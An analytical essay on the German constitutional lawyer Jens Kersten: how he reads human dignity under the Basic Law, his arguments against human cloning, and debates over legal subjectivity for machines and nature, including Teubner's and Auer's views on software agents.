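# Jens Kersten on human dignity and the constitutional line between humans and machines

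## What does the Basic Law mean by human dignity, and how does Kersten read it?

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law (Grundgesetz), opens with Article 1(1), which declares human dignity inviolable and obliges all state authority to respect and protect it. West Germany adopted the Basic Law in 1949, and the united country kept it in 1990. Since 1949, German lawyers have argued about what the guarantee covers, who has dignity, and what the state owes to people who do not yet exist. The Munich constitutional lawyer Jens Kersten contributed a book on human cloning to this debate and later wrote about the legal status of intelligent machines.

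According to Convoco's *Prof. Dr Jens Kersten*, Kersten studied law in Heidelberg, Leeds and Bonn and completed his habilitation at Humboldt University in Berlin in 2004. His book on cloning was his habilitation thesis, the second thesis that qualifies a German scholar for a chair. He sat on the ethics commission of the Charité, Berlin's university hospital, in 2005–2006, taught in Dortmund and Bayreuth, and has held his Munich chair since 2008.

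### An absolute guarantee

Most fundamental rights in the Basic Law have limits. A court asks whether a measure interferes with the right and, if it does, whether a law authorises the interference and whether the burden is proportionate to the aim. With dignity, the court asks only the first question. Horst Dreier, a legal philosopher at Würzburg, set out the prevailing view in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (2001) that every encroachment on dignity is already a breach of the constitution and no competing interest can justify it. A police officer who tortures a kidnapper to find the child violates the kidnapper's dignity, however good the reason. The kidnapper still has his dignity, since on the Constitutional Court's account nobody can take it from him, but the officer violates the claim to respect that follows from it.

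A two-thirds majority in both chambers of parliament can change most of the Basic Law, but Article 79(3), often called the eternity clause, bars amendments that affect the principles of Article 1. It protects other fundamental rights only in part. In its 2004 judgment on the surveillance of private homes (reproduced in the online criminal-law journal HRR-Strafrecht), the Court held that an amendment may restrict a fundamental right as long as it leaves that right's dignity content intact. Parliament may therefore write bugging powers into the constitution, as it did in 1998, if they respect that limit.

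Because dignity is absolute, no one can justify an interference with it, so lawyers have to exclude every tolerable burden when they define what dignity covers. The University of Bonn teaches its law students this, and adds that scholars have not yet settled the definition. Dreier describes two readings. A restrictive reading keeps to the horrors that the drafters of 1949 had in mind, such as deportations and shootings. This keeps the rule absolute, but means it rarely applies in a working democracy. An expansive reading extends dignity even to minor complaints. One man, for example, took his case through three courts because official letters printed the "ö" in his name as "oe".

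The man who complained about the umlaut lost, and his case did no harm. Dreier worries more about courts that combine dignity with a right that can be limited, because they then start weighing case by case and dignity is no longer protected absolutely. Article 1(1) needs a test that excludes complaints like the one about the umlaut but still covers more than deportations.

### From Kant to the object formula

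The test that German courts use goes back to Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* of 1785. Hien (2016) reconstructs the argument in *Menschenwürde als Einheitsideal in Kants Grundlegung*. Beings without reason have only relative value, as things do. Rational beings are persons: they exist as ends in themselves, their value is absolute, and nobody may exchange one for another. Kant derives from this the command to treat humanity, in oneself and in everyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. Because of the word "merely", the command allows some uses of people as means. A passenger uses a taxi driver to get home but does the driver no wrong, since the driver agreed to the trip and could have refused it.

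Günter Dürig, a constitutional lawyer writing in the 1950s, turned this into a legal rule now known as the object formula. The state violates dignity when it degrades "the concrete human being" to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity. Kant had asked individuals to examine the principle behind their own conduct, while Dürig gave courts a test for the conduct of authorities. The test describes what violates dignity, so nobody has to define dignity first. Dreier finds the formula tautological, since it says that dignity suffers when someone is degraded. He sees a larger difficulty in the fact that politics and social life treat people as objects all the time.

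Dreier also doubts that the formula comes from Kant. According to Hien, Dreier argues that Kant ascribes dignity to a purely intelligible personality that facts cannot affect, so a constitution cannot simply borrow the concept to deal with prisons and telephone taps. Hien goes further and holds that Kant has no separate concept of dignity. The formula remains German law despite these objections, because the Constitutional Court's authority does not rest on its reading of Kant. But the objections matter for the question of who has dignity, on which Kant's text and the Court's case law differ.

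### The formula in court

Compulsory data collection is the simplest case. In the early 1960s the state required a one per cent sample of the population to answer a questionnaire called the microcensus. A woman in Bavaria refused to answer any of the 60 questions and was fined 100 marks. The local court that heard her challenge had doubts about the questions on holidays, which covered who had travelled, where, by what transport and in what kind of accommodation. It referred those questions to the Constitutional Court.

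The Federal Constitutional Court, in its *Headnote to the Order of the First Senate of 16 July 1969* (1969), began with Dürig's idea that treating a person as a "mere object of the state" would violate dignity. The state would do so if it forcibly registered and catalogued someone's entire personality, even in anonymous form. The Court upheld the holiday questions because, although they touched private life, they concerned conduct in the outside world and exposed nothing secret by nature, and the authorities processed the answers anonymously. The Court reasoned that everyone, as a member of the community, has to accept some surveys so that the state can plan.

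The woman was an object in the everyday sense, since the state wanted her data for its own purposes and threatened her with a penalty if she withheld it. But the Court decided the case by asking how far the state had intruded on her, not whether she could be called an object. It took the same approach to a full census that had alarmed "even law-abiding citizens" (Federal Constitutional Court, 1983). According to the fourth headnote of that judgment, reprinted by the civil-liberties group freiheitsfoo (2013), the census questions did not catalogue the personality in a way incompatible with dignity. The Court still asked for further safeguards, but it based them on a different right, informational self-determination, which parliament may limit.

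The wiretapping judgment of 1970 exposed the problem. A constitutional amendment of 1968 had allowed the authorities to intercept post and telephone calls without telling the people concerned, and to replace court review with review by a body appointed by parliament. Because it was an amendment, the court could strike it down only under Article 79(3). The majority observed, in a passage Dreier quotes, that people are often mere objects of circumstances, of social development and of the law itself, since they must comply whatever their interests. Taxpayers and summoned witnesses are examples. The majority held that this alone does not violate human dignity. The treatment must also call the person's quality as a subject into question in principle, or show an arbitrary disregard for dignity in the particular case. On this basis, the majority upheld the amendment. Three judges dissented, arguing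 that the state may not treat a person impersonally, like a thing, even with good intentions.

Courts have applied the enlarged test to punishment. In 1976 a regional court was trying a Berlin police officer accused of shooting a drug user who had threatened to report him. The only available sentence was life. The court argued that a prisoner with no possibility of returning to society sinks to "the state of a mere object", in the casebook translation *Life imprisonment*. In its *Headnotes to the Judgment of the First Senate of 21 June 1977* (1977) the Constitutional Court upheld the life sentence on the condition that the prisoner keeps a chance of regaining liberty. It added that the possibility of a pardon is not enough, and that statute must lay down when and by what procedure a prisoner can be released.

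The second point is more telling because pardons were common. By the end of 1975 the German states had pardoned 702 prisoners serving life, most of them between their fifteenth and twenty-fifth year in prison. But one expert told the Court that pardon decisions often came late, with few or no reasons, and that no judge could review them. A prisoner who hopes for a pardon may well go free, but he has no rule to invoke. If a statute sets out when he can be released, he can apply and argue his case. The Court does not put it this way in the headnotes, but it is fair to infer that such a statute lets him take part in his own case instead of leaving the state to dispose of it.

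Parliament responded with a parole provision that took effect on 1 May 1982. According to HRR-Strafrecht, the 1977 judgment largely shaped it. In the *Headnote to the Order of the Second Senate of 8 November 2006* (2006), the Court still allowed the state to keep holding a prisoner who remains particularly dangerous, provided that the chance of release stays specific and, in principle, realistic.

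### Kersten's object/subject formula

Kersten (2004) reads human dignity in terms of the human being's status as a subject. Section 9 A of *Das Klonen von Menschen*, which works out the legal test, is titled normative reconstructions of that status and covers Kant, Dürig, the Constitutional Court and the European Court of Justice, in that order. In discussing Kant, Kersten separates dignity as a moral duty of respect from dignity as a legal claim that people hold against one another, which is the form a constitution can use. He calls Kant's contribution a ban on instrumentalisation and Dürig's a ban on objectification.

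Kersten discusses the Constitutional Court at most length and divides its case law at the 1970 wiretapping judgment. He argues that even before then, the Court tied the object formula to the concept of the subject, and his main example is the microcensus order. In the wiretapping judgment, the majority added what he calls the subject formula. From the life imprisonment judgment onwards, he speaks of a single object/subject formula, which both of the Court's Senates (its two panels of judges) have confirmed.

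The headings suggest a two-part test in which neither part is enough alone: whether the state treats somebody as a mere object, and whether the treatment denies that he or she is a subject at all. The holiday questionnaire does not violate dignity, because a woman who has to report a trip to Italy remains in charge of her life. A life sentence without any prospect of release does violate it. The 2004 surveillance judgment follows the same pattern. Investigating a suspect does not in itself violate his or her dignity, but a kind of measure that fundamentally calls into question the suspect's status as a subject does, and the need for effective prosecution cannot justify it.

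Kersten did not invent this combination. The Bonn teaching text states the Court's test in much the same terms and calls it the object formula. Kersten puts more emphasis on the denial that someone is a subject. If that denial is the wrong, then even a well-meant act, free of cruelty and contempt, could violate dignity. His argument against cloning depends on that possibility.

The weak point is that "subject" is hardly more precise than "object". Dreier warned in 2001 that once lawyers equate dignity with being a subject, Article 1 covers almost every situation in life. Courts limit this risk by working from groups of decided cases, but that helps much less with a technology no court has yet examined than with prisons and questionnaires. Kersten seems aware of this, since he devotes a subsection to how the formula relates to historical and social change and later describes cloning as a case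 without precedent.

### Rights, and duties that nobody can claim

The woman in Bavaria and the Berlin police officer were both existing people with cases before a court. A fundamental right in this sense belongs to a particular holder, who can invoke it against the state. Some scholars, including Dürig, have denied that Article 1(1) contains such a right. They read it as a supreme principle that only the later articles turn into claims. Hien notes that the Court and most scholars accept that individuals can rely on Article 1(1) directly.

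An objective-law duty, by contrast, binds the state even when there is nobody who can yet claim anything. Article 1(1) offers a textual basis, since it obliges the state to protect dignity as well as to respect it. The Court relied on such a duty in its first abortion judgment, in 1975, when it left open whether the unborn themselves hold fundamental rights but held that the state must protect them in any case. Such a duty usually leaves parliament some choice of means, whereas a right gives its holder a claim in the individual case.

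Kersten needs the duty because his book is about future people. Dreier, who reviewed it in the Süddeutsche Zeitung (2005), credits Kersten with seeing that future people cannot hold rights now, and that an act cannot easily injure someone who owes their existence to it. Kersten rejects the makeshift solution of letting rights take effect before their holder exists. He turns instead to the objective-law side of fundamental rights and finds in the dignity guarantee, above all, a "programme of responsibility" for future human beings.

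Dreier thinks this relies too heavily on the objective-law side. Given the 1975 judgment, the constitutional technique is less unusual than Dreier suggests. But that case concerned an embryo already in the womb, and extending its reasoning to one that nobody has created is Kersten's own step. He still has to say whose dignity the state is protecting.

### Who has dignity?

Article 1(1) refers to the dignity of the human being ("des Menschen"). On one reading, every member of the human species has dignity, whatever he or she can do. The Federal Constitutional Court strongly favours this reading. In 1975 it held that dignity attaches wherever human life exists, whether or not the bearer is aware of that dignity. The Court was more explicit in its order of 20 October 1992 on the horror film *The Evil Dead* (included in its *Selected decisions*). It said that human beings have dignity as members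 of the species, regardless of attributes, achievements or social status, and it included people whose physical or mental condition leaves them unable to act meaningfully.

The rival reading grounds dignity in an ability, usually reason or self-determination. It is closer to Kant. Hien stresses that Kant wanted a moral law valid for all rational beings, not just humans, and that he called rational beings persons because of their reason. Taken strictly, this view would grant dignity to a rational being of any origin and leave it in doubt whether a newborn or someone in the last stages of dementia has it.

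The species account avoids that result, and it has an obvious appeal for a constitution written in 1949 because under it, no official may examine anyone for fitness. But it is hard to explain why species should matter. The theologian Jörg Dierken asks whether human dignity is a biological finding, and a genome does not by itself determine how its bearer should be treated. A defender may answer that humans are the beings capable of reason, but that makes dignity depend on an ability again. A defender of the ability account who wants to include infants may point to what they will become, but that bases dignity on potential instead of reason.

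Kersten's position has elements of both. His test is whether something is a subject, which sounds like an ability. Yet in the introduction to his book he extends protection to the totipotent cell, which can develop into a complete individual but can neither reason nor choose. In Section 12, on the beginning of human life, he examines species membership as only one criterion, alongside potential, continuity of development and identity. He also sees a strain in the case law, and titles his subsection on the *Evil Dead* order and the second abortion judgment of 1993 "tension between human dignity and the dignity of persons".

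The two accounts give the same answer for adult citizens in ordinary cases, and the Court has rarely had to choose between them. They give different answers for an embryo in a dish and for a machine that reasons. Such a machine has no dignity under Article 1(1), whatever it can do, if dignity depends on belonging to the human species, but its lack of human parents does not rule it out if dignity depends on reason.

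## Why does Kersten think cloning violates human dignity?

In his 2004 book, Kersten concludes that nobody may clone human beings. He holds that cloning violates the dignity guarantee, the right to physical and mental integrity and the principle of equality. He defines a clone as a person who comes into being without sexual reproduction and shares all, or almost all, of their genes with someone else.

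Scientists know two ways to produce a human clone. In embryo splitting, they divide an early embryo into parts that can each develop into a complete individual, which makes identical twins artificially. In nuclear transfer, the method used to clone Dolly the sheep, they replace the nucleus of an egg cell with that of another cell, which may come from an adult. The clone shares the donor's nuclear genes, but between 0.01 and 0.02 per cent of its genetic information comes from the egg's mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. The match is complete only if the same woman provides both the egg and the nucleus.

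This small difference matters in criminal law. According to lexmea's *Embryonenschutzgesetz*, Section 6 of Germany's Embryo Protection Act punishes anyone who artificially creates an embryo with "the same genetic information" as another embryo, a foetus, or a living or dead person. Parliament passed the Act in 1990, seven years before the news about Dolly. Since courts must read criminal provisions narrowly, Kersten concludes that Section 6 covers embryo splitting but not nuclear transfer. He complains that parliament knows about the gap but has done nothing, so he looks for a ground against cloning in the constitution, which also binds parliament.

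### A duty to people who do not exist yet

A 1997 UNESCO declaration, which the federal government welcomed in a report to the Bundestag, describes reproductive cloning as contrary to human dignity. Dreier objects in the Süddeutsche Zeitung that such declarations rarely specify whether they mean the dignity of the clone, of the "original" who supplied the genes, or of other people involved.

Kersten thinks cloning mainly violates the dignity of the clone, even though the clone has no rights before the act and owes his or her life to it. Philosophers call this difficulty the non-identity problem. A court normally compares an injured person's position with the one that person would have been in otherwise, but it can't do this for a clone, who would otherwise not exist.

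Kersten develops the objective-law duty meant to avoid this problem under the heading *Daseinsvorsorge*, or provision for existence. German lawyers normally use this term for public services such as the water supply. He looks in the Basic Law for passages about the future. The preamble refers to responsibility before God and human beings, and Kersten reads the part about human beings as an aim that binds the state. Article 6(2) makes parents responsible for their child's welfare, and Article 20a refers to responsibility for future generations. He gives most weight to Article 1(1).

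He combines this duty with the precautionary principle, which allows the state to act before it is certain that harm will follow. His central chapter therefore describes cloning as endangering the dignity of future human beings. The duty protects people who do not exist yet, much as a building code protects future tenants who cannot sue today. But a clone, unlike those tenants, will exist only if someone breaks the rule.

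Dreier objects that it is rather paradoxical for the state to protect the clone's dignity by making sure that the clone never exists. He would prefer to justify the ban without referring to future individuals, basing it instead on the conditions under which members of a free and equal society deal with one another. The ban would then protect everyone's dignity more than that of the clone or the person cloned in particular.

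The paradox is a weaker objection than it seems. A ban on conceiving children in order to sell them also protects those children by preventing their existence, yet hardly anyone would call it pointless. But the wrong in that example is obvious, whereas Kersten still has to show that life as a clone involves a comparable wrong even if the parents love the child. Dreier's alternative avoids this problem but depends on a prediction about society, and an absolute guarantee needs firmer support than that. A handful of clones might change very little in how other people treat each other.

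### Three reasons to clone

Kersten tests cloning first against Kant's ban on instrumentalisation and then against the object/subject formula, under which treatment violates dignity if it denies that someone is a subject. Kant's ban forbids using people merely as means, so whether cloning violates it depends on the purpose. Kersten distinguishes three cases of cloning.

In the simplest case, people clone only because they want a child. It is hard to see whom they use as a means, since couples choose artificial fertilisation for the same reason.

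Other parents want a child and also want it to serve somebody else. They might hope that a clone of their sick daughter could donate bone marrow to her. This does not necessarily make the clone a mere means, since the parents can also want the child for its own sake.

Finally, people may create a clone solely to serve others. Kersten puts the breeding of human beings in this category, along with cloning for diagnosis, therapy and research. Diagnosis can involve cloning when a clinic tests an embryo before implantation by removing one of its cells. If that cell is totipotent, the clinic has created a twin, which the test destroys.

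The ban on instrumentalisation clearly covers the last case. Presumably it does not suffice for the others, or Kersten would hardly need a further test. In the title of her 2006 review, *Die Begründung eines umfassenden Klonverbotes im Verfassungs-, Europa- und Völkerrecht*, Silja Vöneky credits him with justifying a comprehensive ban, which has to include the couple who simply want a child.

### Genetic chance and the clone's view of itself

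A popular argument against that couple is that they would be copying a person. Kersten rejects it under the mocking heading "homo xerox?". The argument assumes genetic determinism, the belief that genes determine who somebody becomes. But environment also matters, as do epigenetic factors, which influence gene activity, and identical twins are two different people even though they share a genome. Kersten also questions descriptions of the clone as a "slave" and a "designed product", which make sense only if whoever picks the genome also controls the person. He concludes that cloning has no precedent and that the law has to approach it afresh.

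His own approach starts from the relation between a person and his or her genome, which he treats as a special form of the relation between a person and a body. People don't choose their bodies, but they have to live with them and regard them as their own. In sexual reproduction, nobody else chooses a person's genome either, because chance decides which of the parents' genes come together. In Dreier's summary of the core argument, third parties who deliberately assign a particular genome deprive the future person of a "natural fate" and thereby deny that he or she is a subject.

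Kersten can therefore reject determinism and still object to cloning. The clone's genome may leave them free to become a pianist or a plumber, but someone else chose their starting point, and according to Kersten, personal freedom depends on a starting point that nobody chose.

Much of this comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In an early newspaper exchange quoted by Jungle World, he argued that cloning would violate a symmetry between adults on which the idea of mutual respect has so far rested. Parents have power over small children, but children can reject what they were taught once they grow up. They cannot reject a genome in the same way. *Warum dürfen wir unsere Kinder nicht klonen* (2009), Anja Karnein's article in Forschung Frankfurt, explains that Habermas objects mainly to the cloner's narcissism and to the clone's knowledge that others acted on purpose, rather than to the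 likeness between clone and original or the years between them. People who know they were made in this spirit might no longer see themselves as free and equal members of the moral community.

Kersten refers to Habermas when he discusses the slave and the designed product, and again when he sets out his own argument. He seems to keep the point about self-understanding but drop the images that exaggerate the power of genes. He also turns a claim about relations between persons into one about a single person's status, which the state must protect under Article 1(1).

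Dreier notes that this makes genetic chance the main ethical factor. That puts a lot of weight on chance. Hereditary diseases are also a matter of chance, and nobody thinks they make a child freer. Kersten refers to the opposing view in *From Chance to Choice*, where Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler defend some uses of genetic intervention.

It is also unclear how the argument applies if the parents never tell the clone, because someone who doesn't know he is a clone cannot suffer from the knowledge. Kersten could reply that dignity does not depend on feelings, and the Constitutional Court would support him, since it holds that people have dignity whether they know it or not. But then the wrong has to lie in assigning the genome, and Kersten can no longer explain it by the effect on the clone's view of himself.

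The argument also fits nuclear transfer much better than embryo splitting. Someone who clones an adult chooses the genome of a living person, while someone who splits an early embryo leaves the mixing of genes to chance and duplicates the result. If a doctor implants both halves at once, the children are in the same position as natural identical twins. The objection regains some force if a clinic freezes one half and uses it years later, because the parents then know how the older twin turned out.

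In an annex, Kersten discusses the person who supplied the genes, the "original". He distinguishes originals who gave free and informed consent from those who did not, and divides the second group into people who were unable to consent and people who were never asked. The original already exists and can hold a right, so the non-identity problem does not arise. But an argument from the original's rights seems unable to support a general ban, because many originals would be willing and some would be cloning themselves.

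### Integrity and equality

Kersten supports the dignity argument with one based on the right to physical integrity, for which he relies on animal experiments. In one study of rhesus monkeys that he describes, researchers split 107 embryos into 368 and transferred 13 of them to surrogate mothers, which led to four pregnancies and one live birth. For nuclear transfer, he also examines the rate of malformations, and he considers the danger to the woman who carries the clone. These risks are serious reasons not to try cloning on people, but as Dreier points out, they hold only for the current state of the technology. The dignity argument would still apply if cloning became safe.

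On mental integrity, Kersten discusses the philosopher Hans Jonas, who worried about the clone as a "time-delayed twin". The clone might see their own future in the original's life and lose the spontaneity that growing up requires. Kersten considers the criticism that Jonas separates what the clone believes about the genome from what the genome does. He then proposes a modified version of the argument, which contrasts spontaneity with symbiosis. The modification matters to him because a clone who understands the science knows that the original's life doesn't predict their own.

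Kersten also expects that society would not accept clones as equals. Article 3(3) of the Basic Law forbids disadvantages based on descent, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination based on genetic features. This is his weakest argument. The law normally responds to prejudice by acting against those who discriminate, and no one would forbid a despised minority to have children because the children would be despised. The equality argument is stronger if it concerns inequality between the cloner and the clone. But that version repeats Habermas's argument about symmetry, so it is only as strong as the case for genetic chance.

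### From the child to the totipotent cell

All these arguments concern cloning to produce a child, whereas research cloning aims to produce stem cells. Scientists let a cloned embryo develop for about four days into a blastocyst, a cluster of some 200 cells, and then remove its stem cells, which destroys it. They hope that these cells, which can still turn into many kinds of tissue, will one day help treat disease. In 2003, negotiations at the United Nations broke down over whether to ban both kinds of cloning. An initiative begun by France and Germany would have banned only cloning that leads to a birth, while a proposal with American support would have banned research cloning as well.

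Kersten thinks the distinction between research cloning and reproductive cloning is only a matter of words. On his view, all cloning is reproductive because it always produces a human being, and the only question is when a human being begins to exist. He holds that this happens with the totipotent cell. Research cloning, he concludes, is reproductive cloning at a very early stage, so the same ban applies.

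Biologists only partly agree on where this threshold lies. They agree that each cell of a human embryo is totipotent at least up to the four-cell stage. Most believe that the ability is lost after the eight-cell stage at the latest, but some put the limit at sixteen cells. An experiment could settle this only by cloning a human being, which Kersten rules out. He also asks what would follow if scientists learned to turn an ordinary body cell directly into a totipotent one. Presumably a skin cell would not gain dignity as a result, since it would still need the treatment to become totipotent, but this answer relies heavily on the difference between having a potential and being able to receive it.

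Kersten sees no contradiction between his view of cloning and German abortion law, even though German criminal law protects unborn life in stages and tolerates contraceptives that prevent implantation. He attributes the rules on abortion to the special conflict of a pregnancy, which does not exist between a researcher and an embryo in a dish. He also rejects the idea that embryos may have to be sacrificed for the sick, and compares that demand with other cases in which the state asks for a life, such as military service.

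Dreier agrees with the ban on reproductive cloning but finds this part of the book very disappointing. He argues that Kersten hides the real problem of research cloning, which is that scientists create early embryonic life to destroy it soon afterwards. He says Kersten leaves out the arguments against giving full protection to life before implantation. He also asks what Kersten would tell states such as Britain, Belgium and Israel, which allow research cloning. Many of the international documents Kersten analyses expressly leave that choice to each state. Above all, Dreier cannot see how freedom, equality or mental integrity could apply to about 200 cells that nobody intends to implant.

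This objection succeeds against the argument from self-understanding. A blastocyst has no view of itself, and if it never develops further, there will never be a person whose freedom the assigned genome could affect. But Kersten can make another argument, because he lists research among the cases in which people clone solely to serve others. If an embryo has dignity, then creating it to be used up treats it as a mere means, whatever it can think or feel. This argument depends on whether a totipotent cell has dignity. Dreier calls the thesis that it does highly contestable, and using subjecthood as the test does not make that thesis easier to defend.

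One can oppose research cloning without settling this question. The Nationaler Ethikrat, then Germany's national ethics council, split into three groups. One wanted to prohibit research cloning, another wanted to allow it within limits, and the third wanted to prohibit it for the time being, partly because the method was so inefficient. According to the Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, the council nevertheless jointly recommended that Germany not permit research cloning for now.

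### The germ line, and German law today

Kersten's proposals for an international convention pair the ban on cloning with a ban on germ-line changes, which are genetic changes that descendants inherit. One reason is that a cloner could otherwise try to evade the cloning ban by changing a few genes and arguing that the embryo no longer had the same genome as the original. Kersten also examines whether the Dolly method, which replaces the nucleus of an egg, changes a genome or destroys one. He proposes that Germany amend the Embryo Protection Act's provisions on cloning, the germ line and the definition of an embryo together.

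Editing an embryo is also linked to cloning in principle, because it too replaces chance with a decision. Kersten discusses the germ line in the same pages as personal freedom and genetic chance. But the two are only partly alike, because a doctor who corrects a single gene that causes a fatal disease leaves the rest of the genome to chance, and the patient is unlikely to feel that this has taken away their freedom.

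Parliament has not adopted his proposals. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2025), parliament's research service, report that Germany still has no separate statute on assisted reproduction and relies mainly on the Embryo Protection Act. Under Section 6, anyone who clones an embryo or transfers a cloned embryo to a woman faces up to five years in prison or a fine. Attempts are also crimes, and there is no exception for research. The section still contains the words Kersten criticised, and DRZE's *Legal regulation of research cloning in Germany* refers to a continuing dispute about what "the same genetic information" means. Politicians are currently more concerned with egg donation, which health minister Nina Warken wants to legalise in part, as Leopoldina's *Reproductive Medicine in Transition* reports.

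Kersten has since helped to write a far more liberal bill, published with Gassner and other colleagues as *Fortpflanzungsmedizingesetz* (2013). It starts from everyone's right to use medically assisted reproduction and proposes new rules for egg donation and surrogacy, but it would still prohibit cloning and germ-line intervention in principle. In *Ein modernes Fortpflanzungsmedizingesetz in Deutschland* (2015), the outline of a talk on the bill, Kersten lists a "fixation on the status of the embryo" among the conditions under which German lawmakers work. The phrase sounds critical, which is surprising because his own case against research cloning depends on that status.

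## Can a machine have dignity, and does an enhanced human keep it?

Kersten turned from embryos to machines in 2015 with *Menschen und Maschinen*, an article in the Juristenzeitung. *Die maschinelle Person* followed in 2016. *Relative Rechtssubjektivität*, on autonomous machines and swarms, appeared in 2017 in a journal issue on new theories of the legal subject, *Neue Theorien des Rechtssubjekts*. All three concern the legal status of machines. Whether a machine has dignity is a separate question, because it could hold rights and still have no dignity.

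### Tools, implants and robots that paint

Kersten sorts the relations between people and machines into instrumental, symbiotic and autonomous ones. A laptop is an instrument, a thing its owner uses, but it also holds her letters, photographs and bank statements, so anyone who searches it in secret learns a great deal about her. In 2008 the Constitutional Court responded with a new fundamental right to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems. It derived this right from the general right of personality, which rests on Article 2(1), the free development of the personality, together with Article 1(1). Maatz (2025), in *Deanthropocentric Legal Subjectivity*, cites Kersten for the point that the judgment brings personality rights into the instrumental relation. The new right protects the laptop only for the owner's sake, so in this relation Article 1 protects only the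 human.

In a symbiotic relation the machine joins the body. Drawing on Kersten, Maatz gives dental implants, prostheses and pacemakers as examples. A pacemaker in its box is a thing that a hospital can buy and sell, but once it keeps a patient's heart beating, the law treats it as part of the patient. In another 2017 essay, *Die Konsistenz des Menschlichen*, Kersten argues that the dignity guarantee in Article 1 secures the "consistency of the human" where human actors and non-human "actants" form hybrids. Rossipaul (2023) quotes the sentence in which he says this in *Künstliche Intelligenz in Kommunikation und Kunst*. "Actant" is the sociologist Bruno Latour's word for anything that makes a difference to what happens, whether or not it has intentions.

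In an autonomous relation, nobody steers the machine's individual steps. Rossipaul, who wrote her doctoral thesis under Kersten, applies the three relations to art. Her autonomous cases include Ai-Da, a humanoid robot that produces paintings and sculptures. She reports that Kersten does not think the dignity guarantee rules out new legal subjects from the outset, and she counts him among the lawyers who decide such questions by function. In her own version of this approach, a machine needs no soul, consciousness or will to obtain a legal status, and lawmakers should ask whether a status would help solve the legal problems the machine causes.

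The three relations are harder to tell apart in practice. In *Unterwachen und Schlafen* (2018), Kersten reviews a book on technology that no longer has visible controls. One of the book's examples is a flat for elderly people with a floor that tracks how the residents move and reacts when something goes wrong. The residents accept supervision, and the loss of independence it brings, so that they can go on living independently. Kersten describes this as a conflict within the right of personality. He suggests offering several versions of the system so that residents can consciously choose how much of it they want.

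In the same review, Kersten approves of how one contributor combines Latour's theory, which can describe what machines do, with a concept of autonomy that goes back to Kant. He thinks the Kantian concept provides an ethical and legal orientation that Latour's theory lacks. A robot can therefore act, in the sense that its operations change what happens, without being autonomous in Kant's sense of giving itself laws. It seems fair to infer that, for Kersten, a legal status can follow from the robot's kind of agency, but dignity requires more.

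### Rights without dignity

German law has long recognised legal subjects that have no dignity. Under Article 19(3) of the Basic Law, fundamental rights also apply to domestic legal persons, such as companies, as far as the nature of each right allows. A brewery can defend its property against the state and complain of unequal treatment, but it cannot invoke Article 1(1). In a heading in *Grundrechtsfähigkeit Künstlicher Intelligenz*, Neuhöfer (2023) describes the position of companies as direct protection without intrinsic worth.

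The protection of dignity also does not depend on being a recognised holder of rights, as the 1975 abortion judgment showed. Lawyers can therefore grant a machine some rights without saying anything about its dignity.

It is less clear whether Article 19(3) helps machines. German lawyers explain the rights of companies in two ways. Some look to the people behind the company, its "personal substrate", whose own freedom would be restricted if the state could treat the company as it liked. Others ask whether the company is exposed to the state in the way an individual would be. The first approach gives a painting robot little support, because the robot has no members or shareholders and its owner can already rely on her own rights. The second is more promising, since an authority can delete a program's posts just as it can delete a person's.

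Rossipaul argues that fundamental rights are not confined to the human species and that the missing substrate does not exclude artificial intelligence from them. She proposes partial legal capacity as an interim solution, and would even give a social bot, a program that posts on social media, its own right to free expression. Few German lawyers had considered fundamental rights for machines when she wrote, and she names Kersten as the main exception. One of his reasons, she reports, is that these systems increasingly operate in areas that fundamental rights protect, such as communication and art.

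This reason concerns what machines do for communication and art, not what they are worth in themselves. It fits the title of Kersten's 2017 article, since a relative legal subject has some legal status, but not the full status of a human being. But it may not justify even this limited status, because a court can keep public debate and art open by protecting the people who read the posts or look at the paintings, or the person who runs the program. Kersten would have to show that something important goes unprotected unless the machine itself holds the right.

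Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Constitutional Court, rejects legal personality for animals, nature, things or automated systems. According to Maatz, he warns that it would undermine the exclusive position of human beings. The Basic Law deliberately put the human being at the centre in response to the political crimes of the twentieth century, and he fears that this order would lose its support. Rossipaul accepts part of this concern. With the German past in mind, she insists that new legal subjects must never call the worth of human beings into question.

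Companies have long held rights without making anyone's dignity less secure, which counts against Di Fabio's fear in its general form. Dignity is absolute, so courts can't weigh it against a bot's free expression. The danger is greater for rights they can weigh, such as privacy and reputation, because a court could rule for the bot and against the person. Anyone who wants to give machines fundamental rights needs a rule for such conflicts.

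### Rivers and forests

Kersten also supports rights for nature, and in *Das ökologische Grundgesetz* (2022) he argues for writing them into the Basic Law. Rossipaul cites a 2020 essay by Kersten on the subject. The idea has some precedents abroad. In 2017 an Indian court declared the Ganges a living being with the rights of a person, although India's Supreme Court suspended the order a few months later.

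A river can have legal rights without having dignity. It needs a claim against polluters and someone who can bring that claim to court, much as a company needs directors. Kersten can therefore support rights of nature and still reserve dignity for human beings, the only holders Article 1(1) names. That he does so is an inference from his premises and the wording of Article 1(1).

Not every constitution reserves dignity for humans. Switzerland's requires respect for the "dignity of the creature" when lawmakers regulate genetic engineering, and Neuhöfer considers whether rights of nature could serve as a model for machines. In Germany, the limits of dignity depend heavily on the words "des Menschen", which Article 79(3) makes very hard to change. This protection gives the limits a secure legal basis, but it is not a reason why only humans should have dignity.

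### Teubner, Auer and the gap in liability

Most German lawyers who discuss the status of machines are interested in damages. Teubner (2018), in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte*, argues that society already treats software agents as actors under certain conditions, and that this creates three risks. An agent may make a decision nobody foresaw. People and software may work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions. And several computers may interact so that no single one can be identified as the cause. If an agent orders the wrong goods or gives harmful advice, and its operator can show he did nothing wrong, the customer may get no compensation.

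Teubner thinks each type of software system should receive a legal status tailored to its role rather than full personhood. In *Digitale Rechtssubjekte*, a short version of the argument on Verfassungsblog, he describes this role as digital assistance and says it does not require full legal capacity. A trading agent, for instance, could conclude contracts for its operator without owning anything or having a right to keep running.

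Marietta Auer, who works on private law and legal theory, thinks such a status would not even help. In *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten*, Auer (2019) first argues that legal status does not follow from social fact. Even if algorithms really communicate, the law need not treat them as subjects, or it would have to do the same for ecosystems and plant communities. She adds that, if she had to choose, she would rather give legal capacity to forests, ponds and mudflats, which puts her closer to Kersten on this point than she may have intended.

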